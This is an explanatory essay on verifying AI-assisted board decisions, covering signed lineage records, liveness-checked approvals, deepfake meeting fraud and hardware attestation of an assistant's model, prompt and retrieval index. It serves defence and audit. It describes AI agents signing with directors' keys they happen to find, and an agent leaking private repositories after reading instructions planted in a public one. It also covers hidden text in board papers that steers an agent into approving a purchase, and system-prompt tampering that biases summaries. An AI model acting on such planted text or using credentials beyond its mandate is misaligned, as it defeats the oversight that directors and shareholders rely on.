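The verifier can also follow the graph in the other direction. If the valuation turns out to contain an error, the graph shows everything that relied on it: the summary, C's correction, the resolution (through R) and both versions of the minutes. Without the graph, an auditor would have to open every file and guess which ones relied on the valuation.

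It does not show whether the directors had C's correction when they voted. No path connects the correction with the resolution, and it came too late for the board pack, so R does not cover it. A timestamp token from before the meeting would prove that the note existed by then. The secretary's sent email would be better evidence that the directors received the note. Neither would show that D opened it.

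### Why a true-looking link can be false

Unlike the resolution, which contains R, most drafts contain no digest of their sources. The edited minutes would have the same digest h6 even if the secretary had written them from scratch or copied them from a different chatbot. The parent field therefore records the signer's claim about where the text came from.

A diff, which lists the lines removed from a file and the lines added, doesn't prove that a person edited the AI draft. A verifier can apply the diff to h5 and confirm that the result is exactly h6, but software can compute a diff between any two files, whatever their real history. The digests and signatures would all match even if a secretary accepted the assistant's minutes unread, asked it for a clumsier version, recorded that version as the AI draft and signed the diff as their own edits.

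Timestamping AI output promptly makes this fraud harder but doesn't prevent it. If the assistant's software hashes each output and obtains a timestamp token within seconds, the secretary can't invent an earlier draft if a shareholder sues two years later. The deception has to happen while the minutes are being written, before anyone knows which decisions will go wrong, and few people would go to that trouble for every meeting. Recording the output automatically also means the secretary doesn't control the first step, although the verifier then has to rely on the software and whoever runs it.

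### Approval and authorship in ClawXiv

The secretary who signs the minutes may not have written them. *ClawXiv* (Kornai, 2026) builds this distinction between signing and writing into a format for research papers that people write with AI systems. Kornai argues that if an AI produced the substance of a draft and a person made minor corrections, it is false to treat the person's signature as a claim of authorship. The signature should be read as a statement that the person reviewed the text and released it in its current state.

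The format is a stack of layers. For the minutes, it would look like this:

```
Layer 0:   the AI draft, with model name, time and conversation ID
Layer 1:   secretary's diff + signature over H(layer 0) ‖ diff ‖ time
Layer 2:   A's diff + signature over H(layer 1) ‖ diff ‖ time
Envelope:  signature over the whole stack
```

Nobody may change Layer 0 after depositing it. If B's staff replaced the AI draft, the new draft's hash would not match the hash the secretary signed. To make the stack consistent again, they would need the secretary's key, and A's key as well if A had added a layer. Signing one layer does not endorse later ones. If A deletes E's dissent in Layer 2, the secretary's signature on Layer 1 still covers a text that includes the dissent.

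The person who releases the document signs the envelope. In Kornai's wording, the signer declares "I approve this artifact in its current state" and also states that the layers accurately record its history. A research author may be able to vouch for both, but a board chair usually cannot vouch for the history, because the chair was not present when the secretary edited the draft. A company that borrows the format should probably split the envelope, so that the secretary vouches for the history and the directors approve the text.

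An approval signature suits boards better than a certificate of human authorship would, because directors only have to accept the text, not write it. Edits are useful evidence that somebody read the draft, but a director who reads a good draft closely and changes nothing has approved it as fully as one who rewrites a paragraph.

Layer 0 is the weakest part, because an AI assistant has no lasting key of its own. Kornai abandoned an earlier arrangement in which the operator held a permanent key for the AI. ClawXiv now creates a new key pair for each document, signs the document's hash, publishes the public key and destroys the private one. Anyone can make a new key and attach a model's name to it, so the signature adds little to the operator's own claim. Kornai accepts that accountability must rest with the operator. For the minutes, the secretary is therefore responsible for the statement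 that Layer 0 came from the assistant.

The stack also has no way to record AI text above Layer 0. Suppose the secretary corrects the minutes and then asks the assistant to fix the grammar. The assistant shortens a sentence and drops a condition. If the secretary signs the combined changes as Layer 1, the record will attribute the AI's deletion to a person. Each pass by the assistant should have its own record, which the graph in the example allows.

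Diffs work well on LaTeX, the plain-text format in which many scientists write, but poorly on Word files and PDFs. For images and other non-text files, ClawXiv records only that one digest replaced another, so a verifier can't tell from the record what changed. The scheme was only partly implemented in May 2026, and Kornai reports no tests of it. Attribution can also be coarse in practice. Kornai's own paper lists three AI models as co-authors and describes which versions each worked on, but does not attribute individual sentences. Kornai thinks joint research doesn't need "courtroom-grade" attribution, but board minutes are sometimes used as evidence in court.

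### Recording that a person reviewed AI output

Yamakawa's draft records more about the review and less about the text. The log records the lawyer's response to an AI output as one of three events: "approve" for no changes, "modify" for edits, or "reject". Each event points to the output and identifies the lawyer by a keyed hash of their professional registration number. A "modify" event can include a salted hash of the edits, which keeps privileged advice out of the log. However, a verifier who sees only the log cannot tell whether the lawyer added a comma or changed a price.

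The draft turns these events into a measure called override coverage, the share of AI outputs that a human has reviewed at least once. Full coverage counts as "ideal", 70% to 99% as "good" and anything below 30% as "critical". This measure could mislead a board. If the assistant writes nine calendar notices and one summary of a $40 million purchase, and the secretary reviews only the notices, coverage is 90%, which counts as "good". Stricter settings block the export of important documents until somebody approves or edits them, though one of these settings lets a lawyer bypass the block by giving a reason.

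Yamakawa also recommends flagging any approval that comes within ten seconds of the AI's output. The draft acknowledges that people can wait eleven seconds. A larger problem for boards is that the clock starts when the AI finishes its output, not when a person opens it. A board pack usually goes out days before the meeting, so a director who approves the summary one second after opening it would not trigger the flag. The draft concedes that no technical mechanism can guarantee the depth of a review, and that distinguishing real scrutiny from a glance would require unacceptable surveillance of professionals.

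The length of a log entry can itself give something away. A record of a 4 to 1 vote with a page of reasons for the dissent is longer than a record of a unanimous one, even if both are encrypted. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, makes every record the same size. Software splits the description of an event into a fixed number of parts, such as the input, output, model version and policy in force. It hashes each part and signs the hashes together:

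```
f1 = H(part 1), f2 = H(part 2), ..., fk = H(part k)
record = (f1, f2, ..., fk) + signature
```

Kao found that 8 to 12 fields were often enough in clinical and pharmaceutical work. Twelve fields, each holding a 256-bit hash, take up 384 bytes whether the event was a one-line approval or a rewritten contract.

Kao proves that, with a sound hash function and signature scheme, one record cannot serve for two different events, and nobody without the key can make a valid record for a new event. A chain of records also cannot have two different histories with the same final hash. These proofs assume that any two different events differ in at least one recorded part. If a designer records only how many words an editor changed, two opposite edits can produce the same record without anyone breaking the hash function. The proofs do not cover a key holder who describes an event falsely. Because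 a record contains only hashes, a verifier needs the original event description to check it.

In Kao's benchmark on synthetic events, one processor thread took 28.4 microseconds to make a record, or about 35,000 records a second, and sixteen cores made about 280,000 a second. A hospital network might need that speed, but a board won't, since a single thread could make 200 records for a meeting in less than six milliseconds. The records' constant size is more useful to a company that gives outsiders part of its log, though the number and timing of the records can still reveal that something unusual happened.

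### From a decision to its effects

After the board votes, a company may give some of the work of carrying out the decision to an AI agent. Ali Toygar Abak, the independent researcher who designed *AIREP*, separates four kinds of record that ordinary logs tend to merge. *AIREP* uses "decision" more narrowly than a board would, to mean a ruling by the software that governs an AI system, such as to release an output, block it or pass it to a person.

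Suppose an agent has to send the purchase agreement to the supplier's lawyers. The decision record is a statement that the control software allowed this on the basis of the board's resolution. A control record is a report that an instruction to send the file went out, or that the agent received it. An execution record contains the agent's account of whether it sent the file, failed to send it or held back. An effect record describes what someone observed afterwards, such as the agreement in the lawyers' inbox, and whether the observer was independent of the agent.

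None of these records proves that the next step happened. An instruction may go out and never arrive, and an agent may report an action that has no effect. Abak adds that observing the intended effect does not show that the decision was correct. AIREP also compares the digest of the authorised action with that of the executed one. If the board authorised the $40 million agreement and the agent reports sending the $44 million version, the digests differ. Even if the digests match, a faulty or dishonest agent could have reported the right digest and sent the wrong file.

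When a record is absent, AIREP's checking software reports "missing" instead of inferring success or failure. It has separate results for checks it could not run and for inconclusive evidence. Lineage graphs should be interpreted the same way. In the example, the missing path between C's correction and the resolution does not mean that the directors did not know about the correction when they voted, so the correct result for that question is "unknown".

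Abak tested whether programs apply the format correctly. All 54 commands in the release's validation run succeeded. An outside developer's checking program agreed with the expected results in 17 of 18 cases, and AIREP's maintainers attribute the one mismatch to an error in the expected result. Nobody outside the project had yet produced records in the current version. Abak did not measure speed or ease of use. The format does not require a copy of the policy in force at the time, so a verifier might know which policy the software named but be unable to reconstruct what that policy allowed.

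### When one word reverses a resolution

Suppose the AI assistant drafts a 500-word resolution that includes the sentence "B may sign the agreement before the lawsuit is settled." After a call from C, the secretary inserts "not" after "may". This edit adds only about 0.2% to the word count, but it reverses the instruction to the chief executive. At the next meeting, the secretary rewrites 300 words of another AI draft to match the company's house style. Measured by the number of words edited, the second resolution appears to have far more human involvement, although all of its substance came from the assistant.

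Hashes can't distinguish a changed comma from an inserted "not", because any edit changes the digest. Yamakawa's log would record "modify" in both cases. A diff shows the "not", but it may sit among 80 changes to commas and headings. Software could list edits involving numbers, names, dates and words such as "not" or "unless" first. That would save the verifier time but still miss some important changes. For example, narrowing the definition of "lawsuit" on page one would change the meaning of the sentence about B's authority without changing its words.

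A company should therefore not publish a "percentage written by humans" as evidence that humans decided. If it wants the record to show where a person changed the substance, that person can add a short reason to the edit, such as "C asked that B wait for the settlement." The reason may be false or self-serving, but others can ask C about it.

### Retyped and paraphrased AI text

So far, the assistant's words have been recorded as AI text, but a person can also enter AI text under their own name. D might read an analysis from a consumer chatbot on a phone and type it into the board portal as a comment on the valuation. The lineage record then lists D as the comment's author, with no parents. D did type the comment, but the record omits the chatbot as its source.

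*HUMANLY* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an editor that logs typing, deletions, pastes, use of its built-in AI assistant and the moments when the writer leaves the page. The editor then issues a signed certificate with statistics and a replay of how the text developed. An optional detector uses typing rhythm and editing behaviour to estimate whether a person or an automated system operated the keyboard.

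To test the detector, the researchers collected 20 essays from people and 20 from an AI agent that controlled the browser. The agent was OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, and some of its instructions were to behave like a human. Everyone had 20 minutes to answer an English-test question and could copy and paste. After quality checks, 17 human and 20 agent submissions remained.

The detector caught 17 of the 20 agent submissions and falsely flagged none of the 17 people. Claude Opus 4.8, a general language model that the researchers asked to judge the same logs, caught 18 agents but also flagged one person. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small. A detector that wrongly flags 16% of people would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of 17. A company would also want to test the detector on secretaries and directors, who may dictate, use templates or type with two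 fingers.

The test separated human typing from automated typing, but not people who composed their own text from people who copied an AI's. Zhu and colleagues warn that a writer can transcribe AI output from elsewhere, dictate it or bring it in through another device, and that a certificate does not establish who composed the text. Someone copying from a phone probably pauses and revises less than someone composing, but the study did not test whether the detector can pick up that difference.

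The warning matters because readers may trust such certificates too much. In a separate survey with 30 people in each role, those who inspected certificates rated fairness and trust at an average of 4.36 out of 5. Writers rated their side of the system at 3.73, and some were uneasy about the detailed recording. Directors would have more reason to be uneasy, since an opposing lawyer might want a log of their hesitations over a valuation.

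Paraphrasing is even harder to record. If the secretary rewords an AI paragraph inside the document, the diff shows the deleted and added words but doesn't mark the new sentence as a restatement. Kornai recommends adding a note beside the record saying that somebody lightly reworded the passage, but admits that this depends on good faith. If D paraphrases before typing anything into the portal, the diff has no earlier text to compare. Software could search for similar wording, but two people summarising the same valuation will also write similar sentences.

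### When the idea came from an AI

Sometimes an AI influences a document without contributing any of its words. Suppose C asks a chatbot what a cautious buyer would change about the purchase, and it suggests holding back $5 million of the price until the lawsuit ends. C thinks about it overnight, proposes the holdback at a meeting and explains it in C's own words, and the company's lawyers draft the clause. The lineage graph traces the clause to the lawyers and then to C. PROV has a general "influence" relation that could connect C's proposal to the chatbot, but only C can supply that link.

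This gap is usually tolerable when the question is whether humans decided. Directors have always taken ideas from bankers, rival companies and newspapers without recording the source. If C understood the holdback and could defend it against B's objections, the proposal was C's judgement by any ordinary standard. It would not be C's judgement if C had repeated an AI's suggestion without understanding it, but the graph would look the same.

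The gap is more serious when a verifier counts how many people made the same proposal. If A, C and D each propose the same holdback in separate notes, the graph shows three people with no common source, and a shareholder's expert might take that as strong evidence of independent thought. If all three had asked the same chatbot the same question, their agreement would be much weaker evidence.

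## Tying an approval to a living director

A lineage record names a person or system for each step, but the signature on it shows only that somebody or something used a particular key. This matters most when the step is a director's vote. People tend to read four claims into a signed approval, such as D's approval of the $40 million purchase:

- D's private key signed the resolution's digest, h4.
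- D was the person who used the key.
- A living person was at the device when it signed.
- That person saw the text that h4 identifies.

The mathematics of signatures supports only the claim about the key. D's assistant could be alive, at the device and reading the right resolution while using D's key. Or D could have a finger on the sensor while the screen shows a different agreement. (Whether D understood the text is a separate matter, which belongs to the premise about judgement.)

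### Why an AI agent's signature verifies

Signing software takes a key and a message, and has no input for who or what started it. Some signature schemes, such as Ed25519, always give the same signature for the same key and message. If an AI agent used a director's key to approve a board resolution under such a scheme, it would produce the same signature the director would have produced, and no expert could tell the two apart later.

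An agent can get hold of a key without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose D keeps the key on a laptop, stays logged in to the board portal and tells an agent to "deal with my board inbox". The agent opens the board pack, finds a request for approval and runs the signing software. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes programmers' agents that already use whatever passwords and keys they find on the programmer's machine. The services they log in to can't distinguish the agent from the programmer.

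Theft and planted instructions are further risks. Ganesan recounts a 2025 attack in which malicious software collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, using AI tools already installed there to search for secrets. In another incident, text that an attacker had planted in a public code repository led an agent to publish the contents of private ones. These cases involve programmers, but a director who gives an agent the same access takes the same risk. Hidden text in a board paper, for example, could lead D's agent to approve the purchase.

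Ganesan proposes giving agents their own keys. D would sign a "mandate" that might, for example, let the agent download board papers but require D's fresh approval for any vote. Each of the agent's signatures would cover two flags, one showing that the action is within the mandate and the other that a human specifically approved it. Setting the second flag would require D's phone to show a summary of the action and D's own key to sign a hash of its details. A verifier could then distinguish what D's agent filed from what D approved. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation, and the distinction is reliable only if the agent cannot access D's own key.

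### What WebAuthn's flags record

The usual way to keep a key away from other software is to use a passkey, a key pair that a phone, laptop or USB security key creates for one website. The device normally uses the key only after a gesture such as a touch. Passkeys rely on the WebAuthn standard, and its current version, W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), calls the component that holds the key an authenticator. Each signature also covers a byte of flags from the authenticator, two of which concern the person using it.

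"User present" means that somebody interacted with the authenticator, typically by touching it. Anyone can pass this test, because it involves no PIN or fingerprint match. "User verified" means that the authenticator also checked something like a PIN, password or fingerprint. This is stronger evidence, but W3C cautions that it does not give the website a "concrete identification of the user". If D and D's assistant both know the PIN, or have both enrolled a fingerprint, they count as the same user under the standard. By default, a website requests verification but accepts a signature without it. A board portal should therefore make verification mandatory, and a verifier should check the "user verified" flag.

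The authenticator sets both flags itself. According to Bitwarden, a maker of password software, it determines whether the user is present and can choose how, for example with a button press. The standard allows authenticators that are ordinary software, and a dishonest program could set both flags with nobody present. Ganesan argues that an autonomous process can't operate a passkey because every use requires a human gesture, which is a fair description of a USB key with a physical button but not of every authenticator the standard allows.

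A company can reduce this risk when it registers the directors' keys. Many hardware authenticators can supply an attestation, a signed statement of their make and model, and the company can accept only models it trusts. It should also refuse keys that can be backed up to other devices, because a copy of D's key might end up on a family tablet. A further flag shows whether a key can be backed up. W3C describes an employer that mails each worker a security key with a passkey that stays on that device, and this would suit a board of five. Someone must still make sure D's key reaches D. If the secretary registers the assistant's key under D's name by mistake, every later signature made with that key will verify as D's.

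### Signing a resolution instead of a login

WebAuthn was designed for logging in. The website sends a random value, called a challenge, and the signature over it shows that the login is fresh. Ganesan notes that the challenge can instead be a document's hash, with no change to the authenticator. A board portal could use it like this:

```
approval record:  h4, director D, vote "for", meeting, random value
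challenge:        c = H(approval record)
client data:      c, the portal's web address, type of operation
device signs:     authenticator data (with the flags) ‖ H(client data)
```

To check D's vote, the verifier hashes the resolution to get h4, confirms that the approval record contains h4, and hashes the record to get c. The verifier then finds c in the client data, checks the signature with D's public key, and reads the flags. The record includes the vote because E's key will sign the same h4 when E votes against the resolution. The random value prevents anyone from reusing an old signature to answer a new request.

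A website can throw most of this data away once a login succeeds, but a company that wants evidence must keep it. A verifier will need the approval record, the client data, the authenticator data, the signature and the details of D's registration, perhaps many years later.

### When the screen and the signature differ

Engineers call the goal "what you see is what you sign". In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues call that phrase "intrinsically wrong" because a signer sees only one possible representation of a document's bits.

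WebAuthn widens this gap because the authenticator receives only a hash of the client data and so cannot display the resolution. D reads the text on the portal's page, and the portal computes the challenge. If someone at the vendor has tampered with the portal, it can show D the $40 million agreement while requesting a signature for the $44 million one. D's fingerprint is genuine, both flags are set and the signature verifies.

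A tampered portal might not need to show D an agreement. A vote challenge looks like a login challenge to the authenticator, so the portal could use D's login on Sunday night to sign a vote. The company can make this harder by putting votes on a separate web domain with separate passkeys, because browsers don't normally let one site use another site's keys. That doesn't help if the attacker controls the voting site.

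Josang and Alfayyadh point out in *Robust WYSIWYS* that a compromised signing platform can wrongly impose liability on a signer or wrongly remove it. D might be held liable for a $44 million agreement that D never saw, or might read and approve the agreement and then blame the portal when the purchase goes badly. A verifier who has only the signature cannot tell which happened.

One response is to display and sign the document with software that an attacker cannot easily change. Scheibelhofer's *What You See Is What You Sign* describes a trustworthy viewer for XML documents. Banks have tried separate hardware, giving customers card readers with their own screens and keypads, but such devices are hard to secure. *Designed to Fail* (2012) examines a reader used by the Dutch bank ABN-AMRO, which its manufacturer called the "most secure sign-what-you-see" device ever seen, and shows that the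 claim was false. Even if the device is secure, a purchase agreement is hard to read on a small screen.

For a board, a signing app from a different supplier than the portal's is probably more practical. The app itself would open and display the agreement and compute the digests and challenge. A tampered portal could still send the wrong agreement, but D would then see the wrong price. The company's lawyers could also email each director a copy of the text that director's key had signed. This would come too late to prevent a false signature, but D might notice the $44 million before B closed the deal.

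### How A-Tag makes a signature depend on liveness

A touch or a PIN is indirect evidence that a person is present. In *A-Tag*, Gharib, Burns and Zizi (2026) propose a system in which a phone signs a file only after its motion sensors indicate that a living person is there. All three work for Aerendir Mobile.

Each installation of the app registers once, and the user doesn't have to give a name. The app generates a random identifier and a second random value, and hashes them together. If a liveness check succeeds, the phone's secure hardware creates a key pair and signs that hash along with the public key and a counter set to zero. The private key can't leave the hardware. The app sends the public key and a hash of the identifier to A-Tag's server, with an attestation that the hardware created the key. The server checks the app and the attestation, adds the key to an append-only log and periodically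 anchors the log in a public ledger.

Signing a file produces a "tag":

```
file digest:   h = H(file)
liveness:      stop if the check fails
counter:       n = n + 1
signature:     s = Sign(private key, h ‖ hashed identifier ‖ flag ‖ n)
tag:           h, hashed identifier, flag, n, s
```

The motion data stays on the phone. To verify the tag, someone hashes the file and compares the result with h, gets the public key from the server, confirms with the server that the key is registered and unrevoked, and checks the signature. They can also compare the server's answer with the public ledger. Tagging is fast enough for board approvals. It took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds on an iPhone 14 Pro and a Pixel 6, including one second to collect motion data.

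Gharib and colleagues prove that nobody can forge a tag without breaking the signature scheme or the protected hardware. To link a tag to a living person, they also have to assume that an attacker can't alter or bypass the app's liveness software, or feed it fake sensor readings. The paper is inconsistent about which component enforces the liveness check. In the trust model it is the app's authenticator, but in one of the proofs it is the secure hardware. If only the app enforces the check, malicious software with full control of the phone might get the hardware to sign without one.

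The paper is also inconsistent about the counter. Its description of verification leaves the counter out because the system keeps no outside record of earlier tags, yet in its table of attacks, verifiers reject duplicate or stale counters. Reusing a tag is usually harmless, since it covers only the same file. But if D approves a resolution in February and refuses to approve the identical text when the board reconsiders it in March, B could present D's February tag as the March vote. Putting the meeting date in the resolution would prevent this.

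Gharib and colleagues say that a tag does not identify the person, establish when the signing happened or show that anyone reviewed the file. Because a tag doesn't establish when it was signed, verifiers check only whether the key is valid now. If D loses the phone in June and the company revokes its key, D's vote from February also stops verifying. Verifiers must also reject a tag if they can't establish the key's status, so tags could become useless if the service closes. A company using A-Tag should therefore get a timestamp token for each tag and keep proof that the key was valid that day, so that an expert could check an old vote without the service.

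### How far to trust the liveness check

A-Tag takes its liveness check and error rates from *A-Live* (Gharib, Burns and Zizi, 2026), which it cites as an anonymous preprint, although the same three people wrote both papers. *A-Live* is based on the observation that a hand holding a phone is never quite still, because the muscles make small, irregular movements. Its software records the phone's acceleration and rotation for one second, computes about 50 features of the motion and uses about 100 small decision trees to classify it as human or not.

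The check accepted nine of 61,000 non-human attempts as human on Android phones and tablets, which gives the cited false acceptance rate of 0.015%. It accepted none of 40,000 on Apple devices, though a true rate as high as about 1 in 13,000 could plausibly produce that result. It wrongly rejected real people in 0.43% of attempts on Android and 0.32% on Apple devices.

These are good results, but the non-human attempts came from device farms, services where scripts operate real phones remotely, and nobody was trying to make those phones move as if handheld. Gharib and colleagues separately mounted a phone on a rig with adjustable motors and weights. They report that the check rejected every attack, but not how many attacks they tried. A-Tag's own experiments tested speed and how well images matched after cropping or compression, not attacks on liveness. Image matching has little use for board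 papers, because changing one digit on a scanned contract barely changes the picture.

A-Tag limits a phone to ten attempts a minute. At the Android error rate, an attacker should expect one false acceptance every 6,667 attempts:

```
1 / 0.00015 = 6,667 attempts
6,667 / 10  = 667 minutes, or about 11 hours
```

In eight hours overnight, a script would have about a 51% chance of at least one success, assuming that attempts are independent and resemble those in the study, which is doubtful. The study made 1,000 attempts on each of 61 Android models. If all nine errors came from one model, an attacker with that model would need about 11 minutes on average, while the attack might never work on a different phone. A board should set a much stricter limit, such as locking the key after five failures in a row. On the study's figures, an attacker would then have about a 1 in 1,300 chance of success,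 and a real director would almost never be locked out.

An attacker may not have to fool the check, because it is passive and the tagging steps do not require the person to confirm the file. If an agent on D's phone requests a tag while D is holding the phone to read the news, the check will probably succeed, because D is alive and moving the phone by hand. The false acceptance rate does not measure this attack. A thief holding the phone will probably pass too. I would not count a tag as a vote without a separate confirmation, such as a fingerprint given while the phone shows the resolution's title and price.

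The check also needs motion sensors, which many laptops and desktop computers lack. A director who reads on a laptop would have to pick up a phone. Gharib and colleagues suggest that future phones could confirm a person's presence to another device, but someone would then have to show that the same person was holding the phone and using the laptop.

### Counting the votes

A purchase needs more than one valid approval. Suppose the company's constitution sets the quorum at three directors, and a resolution needs a majority of those present. The verifier starts with a register of the directors in office that day and their public keys. The verifier checks each signature and confirms that every approval record contains the same h4, then counts each director only once, because D may have registered two keys or signed twice after a portal error. The result should show that all five directors took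 part, with four voting for the purchase and one against.

E should also sign, because a signed vote against the purchase counts towards the quorum and gives E proof of the dissent that does not depend on the secretary's minutes. Threshold signatures let any three of five people jointly produce a single signature, but many of these schemes hide which three took part. Separate signatures are better for a board, since a verifier may need to exclude a director with a conflict of interest.

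The register needs as much protection as the votes. If B's staff can add a key under C's name, they can vote as C. The company could anchor each version of the register outside its control and send every director a copy.

If each of the four approvals has an independent 95% chance of being genuine, the chance that at least three are genuine is about 98.6%. Under the same assumptions, the chance that all five signatures on a unanimous written consent are genuine is only about 77%. Independence is doubtful when every director uses the same portal, because tampering with the portal could falsify all the votes.

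A-Tag's tags can't establish a quorum on their own. Because registration doesn't identify the phone's owner, five tags could come from one person with five phones. The company could link each key to a director when it registers the phones, but that would remove the anonymity A-Tag was designed to provide. Adding a tag to a passkey signature doesn't fully solve the problem. D's assistant could enter D's PIN on a laptop and produce the tag with another phone, unless the company had linked D's tags to D's own phone.

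### Impersonation in video meetings

Directors who meet remotely usually identify each other by face and voice. Fraudsters exploited this at Arup, a British engineering firm. According to Dezeen, an employee in Hong Kong received a message about a "confidential transaction" that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in the UK, followed by a video call. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee put aside his initial suspicions and made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million). Everyone else on the call was an impersonation, police superintendent Baron Chan said in Hong Kong Free Press (2024). The fraudsters had found public video and audio of their targets on YouTube and imitated them with deepfakes, which are synthetic voices and faces.

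Arup said none of its internal systems were compromised. The employee was real and made the transfers himself, so a signature from his key on each transfer would have verified. The fraud was discovered when he raised the matter with headquarters.

Signed votes would stop a synthetic D from voting, because the impersonator lacks D's key, but they wouldn't stop someone impersonating A, the chair, from falsely telling the other directors that the lawsuit had been settled that morning. C and D might then believe the lie and vote for the purchase with their own keys and fingerprints.

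Companies can check faces automatically, but Gharib and colleagues warn that masks, high-resolution displays and deepfakes can fool camera-based liveness checks, and that replayed video can pass checks that ask the person to blink or turn their head. It would be safer for each director to sign a fresh challenge with a passkey when joining the call, and for the meeting software to admit only people whose signatures verify. A valid signature shows that someone used A's key to connect, but not that the face on the screen is A's. An attacker who controls A's laptop could replace the camera feed with synthetic video after A joins.

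As an easy extra defence, the secretary can ring each director before an important vote, using a number already in the company's files rather than one in the meeting invitation. The board can also refuse to rely on important news that it hears only during the meeting. If the lawsuit really has been settled, the company's lawyers can get the settlement agreement from the other side and add it to the board pack before anyone votes.

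## Attesting which AI assistant ran and how it was configured

C and D can each approve the right resolution with their own keys and still judge the purchase on a distorted summary. The digest h3 identifies only the text of the AI-written summary. It would be the same if a different model had written those words or if someone had told the assistant what to leave out. To find out what produced the summary, a verifier can rely on the company's statement or ask for a hardware-signed report.

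Suppose the company tells its shareholders that the assistant is a well-known open model with neutral instructions to summarise each paper's main points and risks. B's staff could still bias the summary by adding "treat lawsuits as routine" to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each request. They could also remove the lawyers' report from the documents the assistant searches. The portal's vendor could accidentally do similar damage by switching to a cheaper model that misses a clause on page 140.

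*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) deals with a similar problem at a public agency, where a language model scores grant applications before a human panel decides. The threats include substituting the model or scoring guide, filtering passages out of the application, and hiding instructions in it. A rejected applicant wants to know whether the declared model read the whole application, much as the shareholder wants to know what the assistant read about the lawsuit.

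### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets someone check what software a distant computer is running without trusting whoever operates it. It usually relies on a trusted execution environment, which isolates a program so that even the machine's operating system cannot read or change it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that an outsider cannot learn from isolation alone which program is inside. The processor therefore also signs a report about the program.

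*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the usual terms. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself, here the server that runs the assistant. The verifier, such as an audit firm's software, appraises that evidence. The relying party, such as a shareholder considering a lawsuit, uses the result to make a decision. A court expert who runs the checking software and relies on its answer is both verifier and relying party. The endorser, normally the chip maker, vouches for the hardware and its signing key. A reference value provider gives the verifier the expected digests.

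The process runs like this:

1. As the server starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before running it. The firmware measures the program that loads the operating system, that program measures the operating system, and so on up to the assistant.
2. The verifier sends a nonce, a random value for one use only.
3. The hardware signs the measurements together with the nonce.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
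5. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values and gives the relying party the result.

The nonce stops the company from reusing a report made before somebody changed the system prompt. But a shareholder may want to check a summary two years after the assistant wrote it, which is too late to send a nonce. An outside party, such as the audit firm, would have to send one on the day the assistant writes the summary. Birkholz and colleagues also describe "epoch IDs", values that a distributor periodically sends to many machines. An epoch ID shows that the hardware signed the report no earlier than a given time, and a timestamp token on the finished report shows that it existed by a certain later time.

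A new signature can cover old information because, as Birkholz and colleagues warn, a machine may have collected the values in a report long before signing them. For example, a server that hashes its system prompt only at startup could start on Monday and sign the same digest on Friday, even though somebody changed the prompt on Wednesday.

Who chooses the verifier also matters. *RFC 9334* describes a passport model, in which the company sends the evidence to a verifier and shows the result to whoever asks. That would probably satisfy the supplier's owner. A shareholder who suspects the company should prefer the background-check model, in which the shareholder receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier they choose.

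### What the report has to cover

A report is only as informative as the list of things it measures. For an AI assistant, the runtime configuration includes at least these items:

| Item | How a change could affect the summary | How to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A retrained copy could favour acquisitions | Hash the files when the model loads |
| Inference code | It could cut off the end of a long document | Measure the program and its start-up commands |
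| System prompt | It could tell the model to play down the lawsuit | Hash the full text for every request |
| Tools | A replaced search tool could return only good news | Hash each tool's code |
| Retrieval index | It could omit the lawyers' report | Sign a Merkle root of the indexed documents and a digest of the index |
| Sampling settings | More randomness makes omissions less predictable | Record them with the request |
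| Filters | A filter could delete a passage about alleged fraud | Measure the filter and its rules |

The lower layers are the easiest to cover. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system whose attestation covers packaged software and start-up commands. A loader then checks the model's weights, configuration file and tokenizer (which splits text into the units a model reads) against expected digests before the model can load. The system also checks that the graphics processor is in its confidential-computing mode.

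The digest of the weights must include any adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour. Otherwise, B's staff could add an adapter that makes the model's assessments of acquisitions more optimistic without changing the base model's digest. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) avoids this by hashing the base model and adapter together.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) concentrates on the upper layers. Before an agent runs, its software compares the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with approved versions, and stops if any differs. However, this was a simulation in which the checks ran in the same process as the agent and produced no signed report. Nothing measured the underlying program or the machine, and someone who controlled the machine could switch the checks off.

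Designers most often leave the retrieval index out of the attestation. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) finds that vector stores, the databases assistants search for relevant passages, are unprotected in every confidential-computing framework in use. This gap is serious for a board because someone could remove the lawyers' report from the index without changing the weights, code or system prompt. A company can avoid the problem by giving the model the whole board pack with each request instead of letting it search. Eight documents may well fit in the model's context window, and the root R then identifies everything the assistant was supposed to read.

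### Binding the summary to the configuration

A report that the server started correctly at nine o'clock does not show that it wrote the summary at ten. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, close this gap by having the measured program put a hash of the request and response into the report before the hardware signs it. For the AI-written summary, the program could do this:

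```
configuration:  g = H(digests of weights, system prompt, tools,
                      settings and filters, in a fixed order)
request:        q = H(digest of the staff's prompt ‖ h1 ‖ h2)
bound value:    d = H(g ‖ q ‖ h3)
hardware signs: program measurement ‖ nonce ‖ d
```

To check the summary, the shareholder's expert hashes it to get h3, hashes the agreement, the valuation and the prompt to get q, and hashes the configuration files to get g. The expert then recomputes d and compares it with the signed value. If B's staff added a sentence to the system prompt, g will differ from the value for the approved configuration. If they edited the summary after the assistant finished, h3 will not match.

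The expert can trust d only because the report also identifies the program that computed it, and the expert can read that program's source code. Jin and colleagues warn that the program must not contain a flaw that lets the AI agent run its own commands inside the protected environment. They tested their implementation by changing a line of code in ten trials, a byte of the report in 100 and the response in another 100, and verification detected every change. This confirms that the checks work as designed, but none of the trials attacked the hardware or looked for flaws in the program.

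*KNOX* (2026) uses a similar method and adds an attestation from the graphics processor, where most of a large model's computation runs. The company can file the whole report with its other records. Kao's fixed-size records, for example, can include a digest of it.

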